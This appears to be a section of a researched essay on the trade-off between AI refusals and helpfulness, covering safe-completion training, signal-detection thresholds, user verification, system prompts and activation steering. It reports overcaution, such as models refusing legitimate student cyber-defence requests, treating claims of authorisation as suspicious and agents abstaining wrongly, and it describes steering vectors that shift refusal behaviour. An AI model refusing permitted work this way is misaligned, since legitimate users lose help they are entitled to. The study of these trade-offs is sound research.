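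### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first was a controlled pair built in the same way as OpenAI's o4-mini. One model had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training, which was the only intended difference between them. They had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data. The second pair was two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. These differed in many other ways, including general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method.

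The team tested all four models on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic on sensitive subjects. About two thirds of the prompts concerned illegal activity. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into harmless, dual-use and malicious. It then graded each answer as safe or unsafe and scored the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for harmless and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose a little for harmless and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three groups, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful.

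The team also had three to five human reviewers compare the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. The reviewers did not know which model had written which answer and did not see OpenAI's policy. In the table, safety is the share of a model's answers rated safe or borderline safe, and helpfulness is the share of comparisons in which the reviewer found that model's answer more helpful.

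| Model | Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, first model | Refusal | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair, second model | Safe completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | Refusal | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Yuan and colleagues describe the two controlled models as matched on safety, but the safe-completion model's average safety rating was 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 3, a statistically significant difference. Reviewers rated the safe-completion model's answers clearly unsafe a third less often than the other controlled model's, and GPT-5 Thinking's half as often as o3's. They were also much more likely to choose the safe-completion models when asked which answer better balanced helpfulness with avoiding harm.

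When safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers to these prompts overall, so its rate of moderately or highly harmful answers was at least 65% lower than o3's. Both are released models, and some of the improvement may come from GPT-5's greater ability. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training left safety on the biology prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

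We would expect these results if refusal training had made models less helpful than safety required. The two models in the controlled comparison had the same general abilities and received the same amount of safety training, yet one was considerably more helpful and no less safe.

### Who gained, and who got less help

The automatic helpfulness scores are weaker evidence than they look, because they leave out unsafe answers. Suppose that an old model receives 100 dual-use requests. It refuses 50, scoring 1 for helpfulness each time, and fully answers the other 50, scoring 4. Twenty of the full answers are unsafe, so its average over the 80 safe responses is 2.1. A new model responds the same way but replaces the 20 unsafe answers with safe, limited ones that score 3. Its average is 2.3. Measured helpfulness has gone up, although nobody received more help and 20 people received less.

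The human comparisons avoid this problem, since reviewers judged the helpfulness of every pair of answers, safe or not. But they combine harmless, dual-use and malicious requests. The largest gain in the automatic scores was on malicious requests, where a model can score higher by explaining a refusal or adding safety advice. Those changes may well improve the reply, but they don't reduce false refusals. The gain on harmless requests, which is the most relevant to over-refusal, was small.

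The controlled safe-completion model was also slightly less safe than its counterpart on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, but they still look like an ordinary trade-off within one category, in which a model that tries to answer malicious requests usefully will sometimes give too much information.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. Under the old policy, the model refused anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Now the decision depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods. A change like this can make a model more helpful without improving its judgement, and it can raise the automatic safety grades because more answers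 count as safe. The human reviewers provide a partial check, because they didn't use the policy and still found the new models at least as safe. But the policy change makes it harder to tell how much of the extra help came from better training and how much from the looser policy.

In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 declined to give the technical details that o3 had provided in response to the neutral version of the question. It referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. Someone planning a lawful display or doing a physics exercise gets less from this answer than from o3's. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, presents the example as an improvement, and it may be one if enough of the people who ask are dangerous. But for this request OpenAI made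 the model more cautious without also making it more helpful to lawful users.

In the experiments, rewarding safe and useful answers instead of correct refusals gave people more help on average with sensitive requests like those ChatGPT receives, and safety was about the same or slightly better. This is good evidence that OpenAI's refusal training had not reached the best available balance between helpfulness and safety. The experiments don't show that every group of users gained. They also don't show that the new model is free of trade-offs, because the team compared models at only one setting each.

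### The reply from those who blame the method

Supporters of this view can answer that the pyrotechnics user still got more help than a flat refusal would have given, because the redirected answer pointed them to reliable figures. The comparison with o3's full answer is also somewhat unfair to the new method, since o3 refused the same question when the wording sounded a little more suspicious. A legitimate user who happened to choose that wording would have got more help from GPT-5.

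They can also say that fewer requests now force a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness. Once a model can give part of an answer, the interests of legitimate users and potential victims conflict only where the useful part is also the dangerous part. A model can usefully answer the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting without the dangerous part, but the person planning a fireworks display may need the exact figures that make an answer dangerous. Safe completion works better for the first kind of request than the second, so how much of the tension it removes depends on how common each kind is.

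Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, provide some evidence on whether crude methods cause the tension. With the help of language models, they wrote 115 sets of prompts, each asking for help with the same task in a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version. They gave these to 20 models, and another model graded the answers for safety and helpfulness. When a model answered both the harmless and the dual-use version safely, its helpfulness fell by an average of 0.04 between the two on a scale from 0 to 1, so caution made the answers only slightly less helpful. However, this figure leaves out the tasks where the model gave an unsafe answer to either version, and those may be the ones where safety and helpfulness are hardest to combine.

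The study also found that the safety of a limited answer depends on its form. On dual-use prompts, graders judged 52% of direct answers unsafe. They judged 58% of general answers that stayed on the original topic unsafe, because even an abstract explanation can reveal a weak point or a workable strategy. When the answer first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with it, only 19% were unsafe. The models chose which kind of answer to give, so part of the difference may arise because some requests are easier to turn into safer tasks. The automatic harm scores for dual-use prompts also differed from the average human score by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a difference this large suggests that leaving out details, which is how OpenAI defined a safe completion, is less reliable than changing the task.

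In one way, this finding supports those who blame crude methods, because it points to an improvement that developers could still make. Another result from the same study does too. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe completion, often identified a limited answer or a refusal as appropriate, although it had not given one. It could have avoided these errors without more information about the user.

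GPT-5.4 also scored highest of the 20 models for safe help on dual-use prompts, at 0.63 against an average of 0.48, though that still leaves plenty of room for improvement. Across all the models, about a quarter of the dual-use prompts got a safe answer in some wordings and an unsafe one in others with the same meaning.

### How the method has fared since

Partial answers are now common in other companies' models as well as OpenAI's. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests for help designing proteins, including some related to dangerous pathogens and toxins. On the dual-use requests, nine of 18 leading models often added warnings but still gave some help. Safe completion was slower to work with images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that the GPT-5 models gave safe completions more often than any other family it tested, but on average only 7.9% of the time.

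*OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (MLex, 2025) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that GPT-5 produced significantly more harmful responses than GPT-4o and that safe completion prevented them less well than the earlier refusals. This doesn't directly contradict Yuan and colleagues, who compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, but the advantage they found may not hold for every model and subject. OpenAI later updated GPT-5 for conversations about mental health. On a deliberately difficult test, 92% of the updated model's responses met the company's standards, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. Further training could evidently correct many of the first version's failures, though this test didn't measure whether the update also caused more false refusals.

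Joint gains have continued with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. It was also less likely to add unnecessary or judgemental warnings. OpenAI built the safety tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the improvement on ordinary requests may be smaller. But if much of the earlier tension was avoidable, we would expect a further joint gain like this one, a year after GPT-5.

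According to the same system card, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Like a verified business account, such a flag can reduce both kinds of error across all users. But the stricter setting will also turn away some flagged users with legitimate questions, and OpenAI has to decide how many.

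## The view that a trade-off survives every improvement

People who hold this view can accept all the joint gains described so far. They argue that a model with incomplete information will make some mistakes however it decides, so somebody has to settle how much suspicion justifies a refusal. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, make the same point about people who judge uncertain evidence. Training can make the mistakes rarer, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones are worse.

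### The same words from different people

Computer security provides clear examples, because defenders study attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the question "how does this persistence mechanism work?", which refers to a way of keeping malicious software running after a restart. A defender might ask this to remove the software, and an attacker to install it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in. The paper concludes that nobody can reliably deduce intent from the request alone.

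Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 requests that students made during a US college competition in defending live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 responded to 12.2% of them with a refusal or a vague answer. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. It was highest, at 43.8%, for requests about making a system harder to attack.

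People who blame crude methods would say that most of these refusals protected nobody, and they may well be right. One of the three models refused 6.6% of the requests and another refused 19.5%, so the wording of the requests alone doesn't explain the higher rate. But the data contain no requests from attackers, so we can't tell how much more help attackers would have got from the model that refused less.

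When shopkeepers and thieves ask a question in identical words, a model cannot tell them apart from the text. In the earlier shoplifting example, there were 19 shopkeepers for every thief, so answering everyone is better than refusing everyone only if helping a thief is less than 19 times as bad as refusing a shopkeeper. Even a perfect understanding of the text would not settle whether it is. A partial answer may do less harm than either option, but choosing it also requires comparing what the shopkeepers lose with what the thieves gain.

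### The best threshold

The same comparison gives the best threshold for any system that scores requests. Let p be the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. To keep things simple, suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. For a request with a given score, refusing is better when

p × (height of the harmful curve) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (height of the harmless curve) × (cost of a false refusal).

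The left side is proportional to the expected cost of answering, and the right side to the expected cost of refusing. The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio, so the system should refuse when

likelihood ratio > β, where β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss).

For normal curves of equal spread, the likelihood ratio at a score x is exp(d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to β, taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best cut-off:

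k* = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'.

If harmful and harmless requests are equally common and the two errors are equally bad, β is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which puts the cut-off halfway between the averages. Lynn and colleagues illustrate this with someone who looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to drive or cycle to work. It rains on half of all days, and the chance of rain the person judges from the sky averages 60% before wet days and 40% before dry ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the person should drive whenever the chance looks higher than 50%.

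Lynn and colleagues give all four outcomes a value, including the two correct ones. The loss from a false refusal is then the difference in value between answering a harmless request and refusing it, so it includes the good the answer would have done.

The base rate can matter as much as the costs. If the share of harmful requests falls from 1% to 0.1%, β rises about tenfold, just as it would if misses became ten times less serious. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) apply signal detection to the philosophical question of how far moral and social values should affect the amount of evidence a scientist demands. They conclude that nobody can set such a threshold without considering base rates. This is a practical problem for developers who tune models on test sets, where harmful requests may be much more common than in real use. In XSTest, for example, 44% of the prompts are harmful. If only 1% of real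 requests were harmful, the best β would be about 79 times higher than on the test, and a model using the test's threshold would refuse far too often.

### Two developers with the same model

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and two developers have the same model but weigh its errors differently. One thinks a miss is as bad as 10 false refusals, which gives a β of 99/10 = 9.9. The other thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, which gives a β of 99/1,000 = 0.099. With a d' of 3, their best cut-offs are 1.5 + ln(9.9)/3 = 2.26 and 1.5 + ln(0.099)/3 = 0.73. The table shows the resulting errors, and those for a better model with a d' of 4. The last two columns count the errors in 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

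| d' | Cost of a miss, in false refusals | k* | False refusal rate | Miss rate | False refusals | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2.26 | 1.2% | 23% | 120 | 23 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% | 2,300 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.57 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 50 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.42 | 7.8% | 0.5% | 770 | 0.5 |

Both developers get a joint gain from the better model, but they still disagree about where to set it. With the older model, moving from the lenient to the strict setting prevents about 22 misses and causes about 2,180 extra false refusals. With the better model, it prevents about 7 misses and causes about 720 extra false refusals. The improvement cuts the number of requests affected by the choice of setting by two thirds, but the strict setting still causes about 100 extra false refusals for each miss it prevents.

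If further progress raised d' to 6, the two settings would differ by only about 40 false refusals and 0.4 misses per 10,000 requests. A service that handled a billion requests a day would still be choosing between about 40,000 more harmful answers and 4 million more false refusals, though someone who expects the tension to disappear can reasonably point to how small the difference is per request.

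*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a real filter that still has this trade-off, even though it separates its test prompts very well. On 970 prompts, it achieved an average precision of 0.997, where 1 would mean that every harmful prompt scored above every harmless one. Stricter thresholds still made the system refuse more legitimate requests, and looser ones made it answer more harmful requests. The threshold mattered less for AdvBench, an easier set of harmful prompts, than for the unsafe questions in XSTest. The best threshold was 0.60 when judged by how well the filter classified the prompts and 0.74 when judged by the system's final decisions.

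### Who decides how bad a miss is

Linder and colleagues propose that developers rate a cybersecurity request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would demonstrate
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

Linder and colleagues ignore the user's stated purpose, since attackers can hide theirs. One of their sample policies is very strict and allows only low-risk requests with at least a moderate benefit for defenders. Others use all five ratings and allow more. They don't recommend any single policy, because the right one depends on how much risk an organisation will tolerate. Two companies could therefore agree on every rating and still refuse different requests.

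They may also disagree about the facts, because the harm from a miss is hard to estimate. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose that 99% of misses are as bad as one false refusal, and the other 1% are as bad as 100,000. The average miss is then about as bad as 1,000 false refusals. But someone who examined 50 misses would have a 60% chance of seeing only mild ones, and might reasonably conclude that a miss is no worse than a false refusal.

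A model has a threshold even if nobody chose one. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models the same requests with and without a blank image attached. On three of four commercial models, the image raised refusals of borderline harmless prompts by 23 to 51 percentage points. It also reduced harmful answers to a matching set of harmful prompts by 5 to 18 points. This looks like a stricter threshold, but the effect varied with the image's colour and size, which carry no information about risk.

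Whether such a shift is worthwhile depends on the same quantities as before. If it raised the false refusal rate by 40 points and lowered the miss rate by 10 points, and one in ten borderline prompts was harmful, it would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 36 times as bad as a false refusal. Someone who blames crude methods can fairly call the sensitivity to blank images a defect in training. Removing the defect would make the model consistent, but the developer would still have to decide whether the stricter or the looser behaviour was right.

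The benefit of this extra caution also shrank as models improved. One openly available model answered only 2% of harmful prompts without an image, so it had almost no room to improve. Adding the image still raised its refusal rate on borderline harmless prompts by 29 percentage points.

### Asking users about their purpose

One objection is that the model can ask what the answer is for. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing the purpose helps. They took 398 requests that seemed harmful and gave each a harmless purpose, such as learning how parody accounts work for a course on social media marketing. For each request, they made a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve that purpose. They simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. In some, the user explained the purpose, while in others the user only complained, reworded the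 request or said things like "I see".

The models' first replies covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. Coverage was 25.1% to 72.1% when the original request included the purpose, and 37.0% to 75.2% when users explained themselves over several turns. Complaining without adding information made the next reply less useful and no safer. Zheng and colleagues argue that unresolved ambiguity accounts for much of the apparent trade-off, and that conversation can address it.

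Some of the results strongly support them. Stating the purpose at the start raised GPT-5-mini's coverage from 37.6% to 72.1%, while its average harm score rose only from 1.5 to 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. The checklists also excluded anything the team's filters judged useful for causing harm. In principle, then, a model could have given all the listed information to anyone, and low coverage in the first reply was largely a failure to work out what the person might legitimately need. But these exclusions also mean the study didn't measure the hardest cases, in which the legitimate user needs the dangerous information.

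For every model Zheng and colleagues tested, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply was higher after clarifications than after the first reply alone. The increase ranged from 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.6 points for Qwen3-Next-80B, which went from 9.4% to 65.0%. Some of the increase occurs because a longer conversation has more replies that could be harmful. Harm scores also rose when users clarified nothing, though by less. The large differences between models suggest that better training could prevent much of the increase, but no model was best on both usefulness and safety.

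All of the simulated users had harmless purposes, so the study doesn't show what would happen if malicious users lied about theirs, for example by claiming to be taking a marketing course. How much a stated reason should count depends on how often harmless and malicious users each give it. If half of harmless users and a quarter of malicious ones say they are security researchers, the claim halves the odds that a request is harmful. If all malicious users start saying it because they learn that it works, the claim doubles the odds instead.

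This may explain another finding from the cyber-defence competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. Removing these statements from the same requests reduced refusals to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them. Treating the claims with suspicion was a mistake in the competition, where every claim was true, but whether it would be a mistake with the general public depends on how often people lie about being authorised.

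### Checking who users are

A verified identity is harder to fake than a stated reason. Linder and colleagues suggest tiers of access, from basic registration to full identity checks, with fewer restrictions for users who verify more. They expect this to better balance defenders' needs against the risk of misuse, but not to remove the risk, since a verified user can still misuse an answer.

The earlier example, with a d' of 3 and a developer who counts one miss as being as bad as 1,000 false refusals, shows how this could work. Suppose half of all requests now come from verified users, and only 0.1% of those requests are harmful. If the overall share of harmful requests stays at 1%, then 1.9% of requests from unverified users must be harmful. The best cut-off is now different for each group.

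| Group | Harmful share | k* | False refusal rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 1% | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |
| Verified users | 0.1% | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Unverified users | 1.9% | 0.51 | 30% | 0.6% |

False refusals fall from about 2,300 to 1,800 per 10,000 requests, and misses fall from 1.2 to 0.9. This is a joint gain, but harmless users who don't verify are worse off, because the model now refuses 30% of their requests instead of 23%. They might include students, independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them, and people who don't want their name attached to a sensitive question. The developer could protect them by keeping the old threshold for unverified users, but misses would then rise to about 1.4, more than before verification. Users who do verify must give up personal information. Verification therefore reduces the original conflict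 partly by adding a choice about access and privacy.

### When the choice becomes too small to matter

An intermediate view is that the trade-off always exists in principle but can become negligible for ordinary requests, while remaining large where a single mistake would be very harmful. Claude's constitution comes close to this view. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and to choose its response as a policy for all of them. If the users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or concerned about safety. The information is also easy to find, so Claude can say what not to mix and why. It should be more hesitant if they ask for detailed instructions for making such gases at home.

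The constitution says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. It says Claude can do other tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage or because the benefit to everyone else is high. If Claude can only answer or refuse, the formula implies that refusing at one in a million makes sense only if helping a malicious user is about a million times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. Answering a mostly malicious group makes sense only if helping a malicious user is less bad than refusing a legitimate one.

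Differences this large still matter for a very good system. With a d' of 6 and 1% of requests harmful, a developer who considers a miss as bad as 10 false refusals should wrongly refuse only about 0.04% of harmless requests. If a miss is as bad as a million false refusals, the same system should wrongly refuse about 7%. The figures depend on the assumed shape of the curves, but for any curves that overlap, treating misses as worse means wrongly refusing more harmless requests.

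The intermediate view also helps explain why Anthropic can seem to be on both sides. The constitution objects to needless refusals partly because they weaken the case that safety and helpfulness aren't at odds. But it also says that Claude shouldn't give serious help with making biological weapons even to someone who is probably a vaccine researcher, because the risk of helping the wrong person is too high. Anthropic's safety filters cover some of the same subjects, and failing to catch something there could also do extreme harm.

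Hasan and Biswas reach a related conclusion about whole models. They say that neither strict nor permissive models are better for every use, since strict ones reduce harmful output in sensitive settings but are less usable, while permissive ones need more checking afterwards. They also found almost no correlation between the two error rates across their 21 models, which shows that a high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe. But the models differ in judgement as well as in threshold, and a poor model can do badly on both errors, so the finding doesn't show how either error would change if a developer changed one model's threshold.

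## Do prompts, steering and new model versions improve judgement or move the threshold?

Researchers study how both kinds of error change when a model becomes more or less ready to refuse. They keep the model and the requests the same, and change either its instructions or its internal activations while it runs. If such changes regularly reduced both kinds of error, much of the trade-off in current models would be easy to avoid. So far they have mostly moved the threshold for refusing, and judgement has varied far more between models than between settings of the same model.

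### Eight kinds of system prompt

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. Each kind set a different priority, such as answering directly where possible, refusing anything that might enable harm, asking about unclear intentions, answering only when the model had enough evidence, or giving limited help when full help would be unsafe.

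Each kind of prompt came at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, such as "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt stated when to apply the priority, and the third level also specified what to do in uncertain cases. There were three wordings of each, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten openly available models received every prompt with the same 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest, 600 of which were unsafe. Because of the cost, three commercial models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests.

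Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d' and c for every combination of model, kind of prompt and level of clarity, and estimated how much each factor mattered. Their measure, partial η², is the variation that one factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains.

| Factor | Partial η² for d' | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
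| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The average threshold, c, was lowest (0.302) with prompts that put refusal first and highest (0.553) with prompts that put answering first. All 13 models refused more readily with refuse-first prompts than with answer-first ones. For a model with a d' of 2.4, about the average, switching from answer-first to refuse-first prompts would cut misses from 26% to 18% and raise false refusals from 4.0% to 6.7%.

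Clearer prompts had a similar effect. From the vaguest level to the most detailed, c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d' rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a change that could be chance. At those averages, misses would fall from 25% to 20% and false refusals would rise from 4.6% to 5.8%. Detailed criteria mainly made the model refuse more, rather than helping it work out which requests to refuse, possibly because nearly all the detailed versions mention refusing or withholding something, including those that put answering first.

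The kind of prompt had some effect on d', which averaged 2.46 with answer-first prompts and 2.25 with prompts about evidence. This gap of 0.21 matters less than the gap of 0.25 in c, because a change of 0.25 in c moves the z-scores of both error rates by 0.25, whereas a change of 0.21 in d' moves each by only about 0.1. Some of the gap in d' may not reflect judgement. Prompts that told models to ask about unclear intentions also had a low d', at 2.28, and the calculation counts a clarifying question about a harmful request as a miss. Answer-first prompts had both the highest threshold and the highest d', and unequal spreads could produce that pattern by themselves.

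### How far to trust these figures

The models' average d' ranged from 0.98, for a version of Llama that DeepSeek had retrained to reason step by step, to 4.08, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a balanced threshold, a d' of 0.98 means an error rate of 31% for both kinds of request, and a d' of 4.08 means a rate of 2%.

The figures for the commercial models are much less reliable than the rest. Only 28 requests were common to all 13 models, and eight of those were unsafe. If a model that always refused all eight instead consistently answered one of them, its d' would fall by about 1.3. We therefore can't conclude that Gemini judges requests better than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 3.14, or Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 2.88.

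The finding about prompts is more robust. Among the ten models that received all 850 requests, the kind of prompt had a partial η² of 0.063 for d' and 0.360 for c. On the 28 common requests, the figures were 0.060 and 0.215. But Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated their ROC curves instead of measuring them, so the curves don't independently confirm that prompts move a model along a single curve.

A small language model sorted the replies into refusals, full answers, clarifying questions and other types without seeing the requests. One person checked 105 replies from the commercial models, and their labels matched the automatic ones 69% of the time. Most disagreements were about limited help. The person found 27 replies of this type, but the model labelled only five of them correctly and labelled 15 as full answers. Confusing limited help with full answers does not affect d', which counts both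 as non-refusals, but it probably hides some of the prompts' effect. Prompts that asked for limited help raised its measured share of replies from 2.8% to 6.8%, and the true increase may be larger. Replacing dangerous answers with useful, safe ones would be a real improvement, but it would not change d'.

### Instructions that did improve judgement

Some instructions have raised d' by more. *AgentAbstain* tests AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel or managing files, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing piece of information, contradictory instructions or a broken tool, and the agent should decline or ask. Most of these cases involve possible mistakes rather than malicious users, so they bear on harmful requests only by analogy. But the agent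 can make the same two kinds of error, by abstaining wrongly or failing to abstain when it should.

AgentAbstain added one of two instructions to the system prompts of three models. The mild one was a single sentence saying that the agent may decline or ask a question if something is unclear. The strong one listed what to check before acting and required the agent to stop if any check failed. The missed abstentions in the table are calculated from the reported d' and c.

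| Model | Added instruction | d' | c | Wrongful abstentions | Missed abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 1.49 | 0.85 | 5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mild | 1.72 | 0.42 | 10% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 1.90 | 0.24 | 12% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 1.32 | 0.76 | 8% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mild | 1.35 | 0.38 | 15% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 1.80 | 0.40 | 10% | 31% |
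| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 1.73 | 0.01 | 19% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mild | 1.79 | −0.34 | 29% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 1.77 | −0.65 | 41% | 6% |

For Claude Opus 4.7, both instructions only lowered the threshold, and the strong one made it abstain wrongly on two tasks in five. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, replacing the mild instruction with the strong one reduced both kinds of error and hardly changed the threshold. So a prompt can produce a joint gain without retraining.

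The team wrote the strong instruction knowing what kinds of problem were in the test, which a developer would not normally know, so it described what the agents should look for. A prompt that specifies what counts as a reason to stop adds information about the task, unlike one that only says "be careful". Even so, no model made fewer errors of both kinds with an added instruction than with none.

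The safety instruction that Röttger and colleagues gave an early Mistral model also seems to have improved its judgement. The model refused more safe questions, but it fully answered so many fewer unsafe ones that d' rose from about 2.1 to 3.1, if partial refusals count as correct in both cases. Without the instruction, it answered most unsafe questions in full, so it may have been answering many that it could recognise as unsafe. If so, instructions should help most with models that haven't already been trained to refuse the questions they can recognise as unsafe, and may do little for a model like Claude Opus 4.7.

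### Steering in eleven directions

Steering changes a language model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. Researchers can average a layer's activations over requests that the model refuses and subtract the average over requests that it answers. The result is a direction, and adding a positive multiple of it to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse.

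Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found eleven such directions in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each came from a different kind of request, such as hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, or tasks that a text model can't do. The directions were clearly distinct. In the model the team examined most closely, their cosine similarity was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

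The team tested whether steering along some directions, perhaps those closer to how the model represents real harm, would increase correct refusals more than false ones. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per model, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. Steering raised both refusal rates together. In Google's Gemma 2, for example, refusals of harmful prompts rose to between 92% and 100%, depending on the direction, and refusals of harmless ones to between 93% and 100%. Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, between 47.5% and 53.5% of decisions were correct, compared with 50% before steering.

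The directions differed mainly in how the steered models refused. One direction led to refusals emphasizing that the model was an AI without feelings or a body. Another led to replies that it didn't understand, and others led to moral objections or disclaimers about professional advice.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose that the model's later layers compute a refusal score as a weighted sum of the activations x, written w·x, and that the model refuses when the score exceeds a cut-off k. Steering adds α times a direction r to the activations, so the score becomes

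w·(x + αr) = w·x + α(w·r).

The second term is the same for every request, so refusing when the new score exceeds k is the same as refusing when the old score exceeds k − α(w·r). Steering in any direction therefore only moves the cut-off, and the direction affects how far it moves for a given α. This is a reasonable first approximation, but real models don't compute a plain weighted sum, so steering can affect some requests more than others.

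The large number of directions tested makes the experiment look like stronger evidence than it is. At the reported strengths, most of the steered models refused nearly everything, so the directions had little room to differ. The test set also contained far more of each model's own mistakes than ordinary use would. In a second version, the team built the steering directions from small sets of more interpretable internal features. This gave slightly better results in Gemma, where up to 56% of decisions were correct, but worse ones in Llama. Steering can evidently change a model's judgement, sometimes for the worse. The worst result came from steering Llama with crime-related features, which raised refusals of harmless prompts to 98% and refusals of harmful ones only to 59%.

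### A vector designed to avoid false refusals

Joad and colleagues took their directions straight from averages. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, instead searched for a vector that would affect harmful and harmless requests differently. They start with an ordinary refusal vector and adjust it in small steps. The goal is for harmful requests to produce activations in a later layer close to those caused by ordinary steering, and for harmless requests to produce activations there close to those of the unsteered model. The method minimises the sum of the two mismatches, with a weight that determines how much the harmless requests count, so setting the weight means choosing how to balance the two aims.

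The resulting vector is still the same for every request. If refusal depended on a plain weighted sum, the method could only move the threshold. It can improve judgement only to the extent that the later layers respond to the vector differently for different requests.

The team tested the vectors on 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones that look harmful. The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns give d' calculated from these rates. The first of these counts only full answers to harmless requests as correct, and the second also counts partial answers.

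| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless: full answer | Harmless: full or partial answer | Harmful: answered | d' (full only) | d' (full or partial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 56.3% | 95.3% | 32.5% | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary refusal vector | 38.4% | 88.4% | 14.1% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| OPIUM | 61.3% | 94.3% | 27.5% | 0.9 | 2.2 |

When steered with OPIUM, the model fully answered more harmless requests and answered fewer harmful ones than it did unsteered. This joint gain from a single fixed vector contradicts the simple view that steering only moves a threshold. But each improvement amounts to only 16 requests, so chance could account for much of the difference.

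The gain also depends on whether partial answers count as answers. OPIUM turned some partial answers into full ones, which helps when the request is harmless. But it also raised outright refusals of harmless requests from 4.7% to 5.7%. If partial answers count as answers, d' is nearly the same in all three rows, and the three versions of the model seem to differ mainly in threshold.

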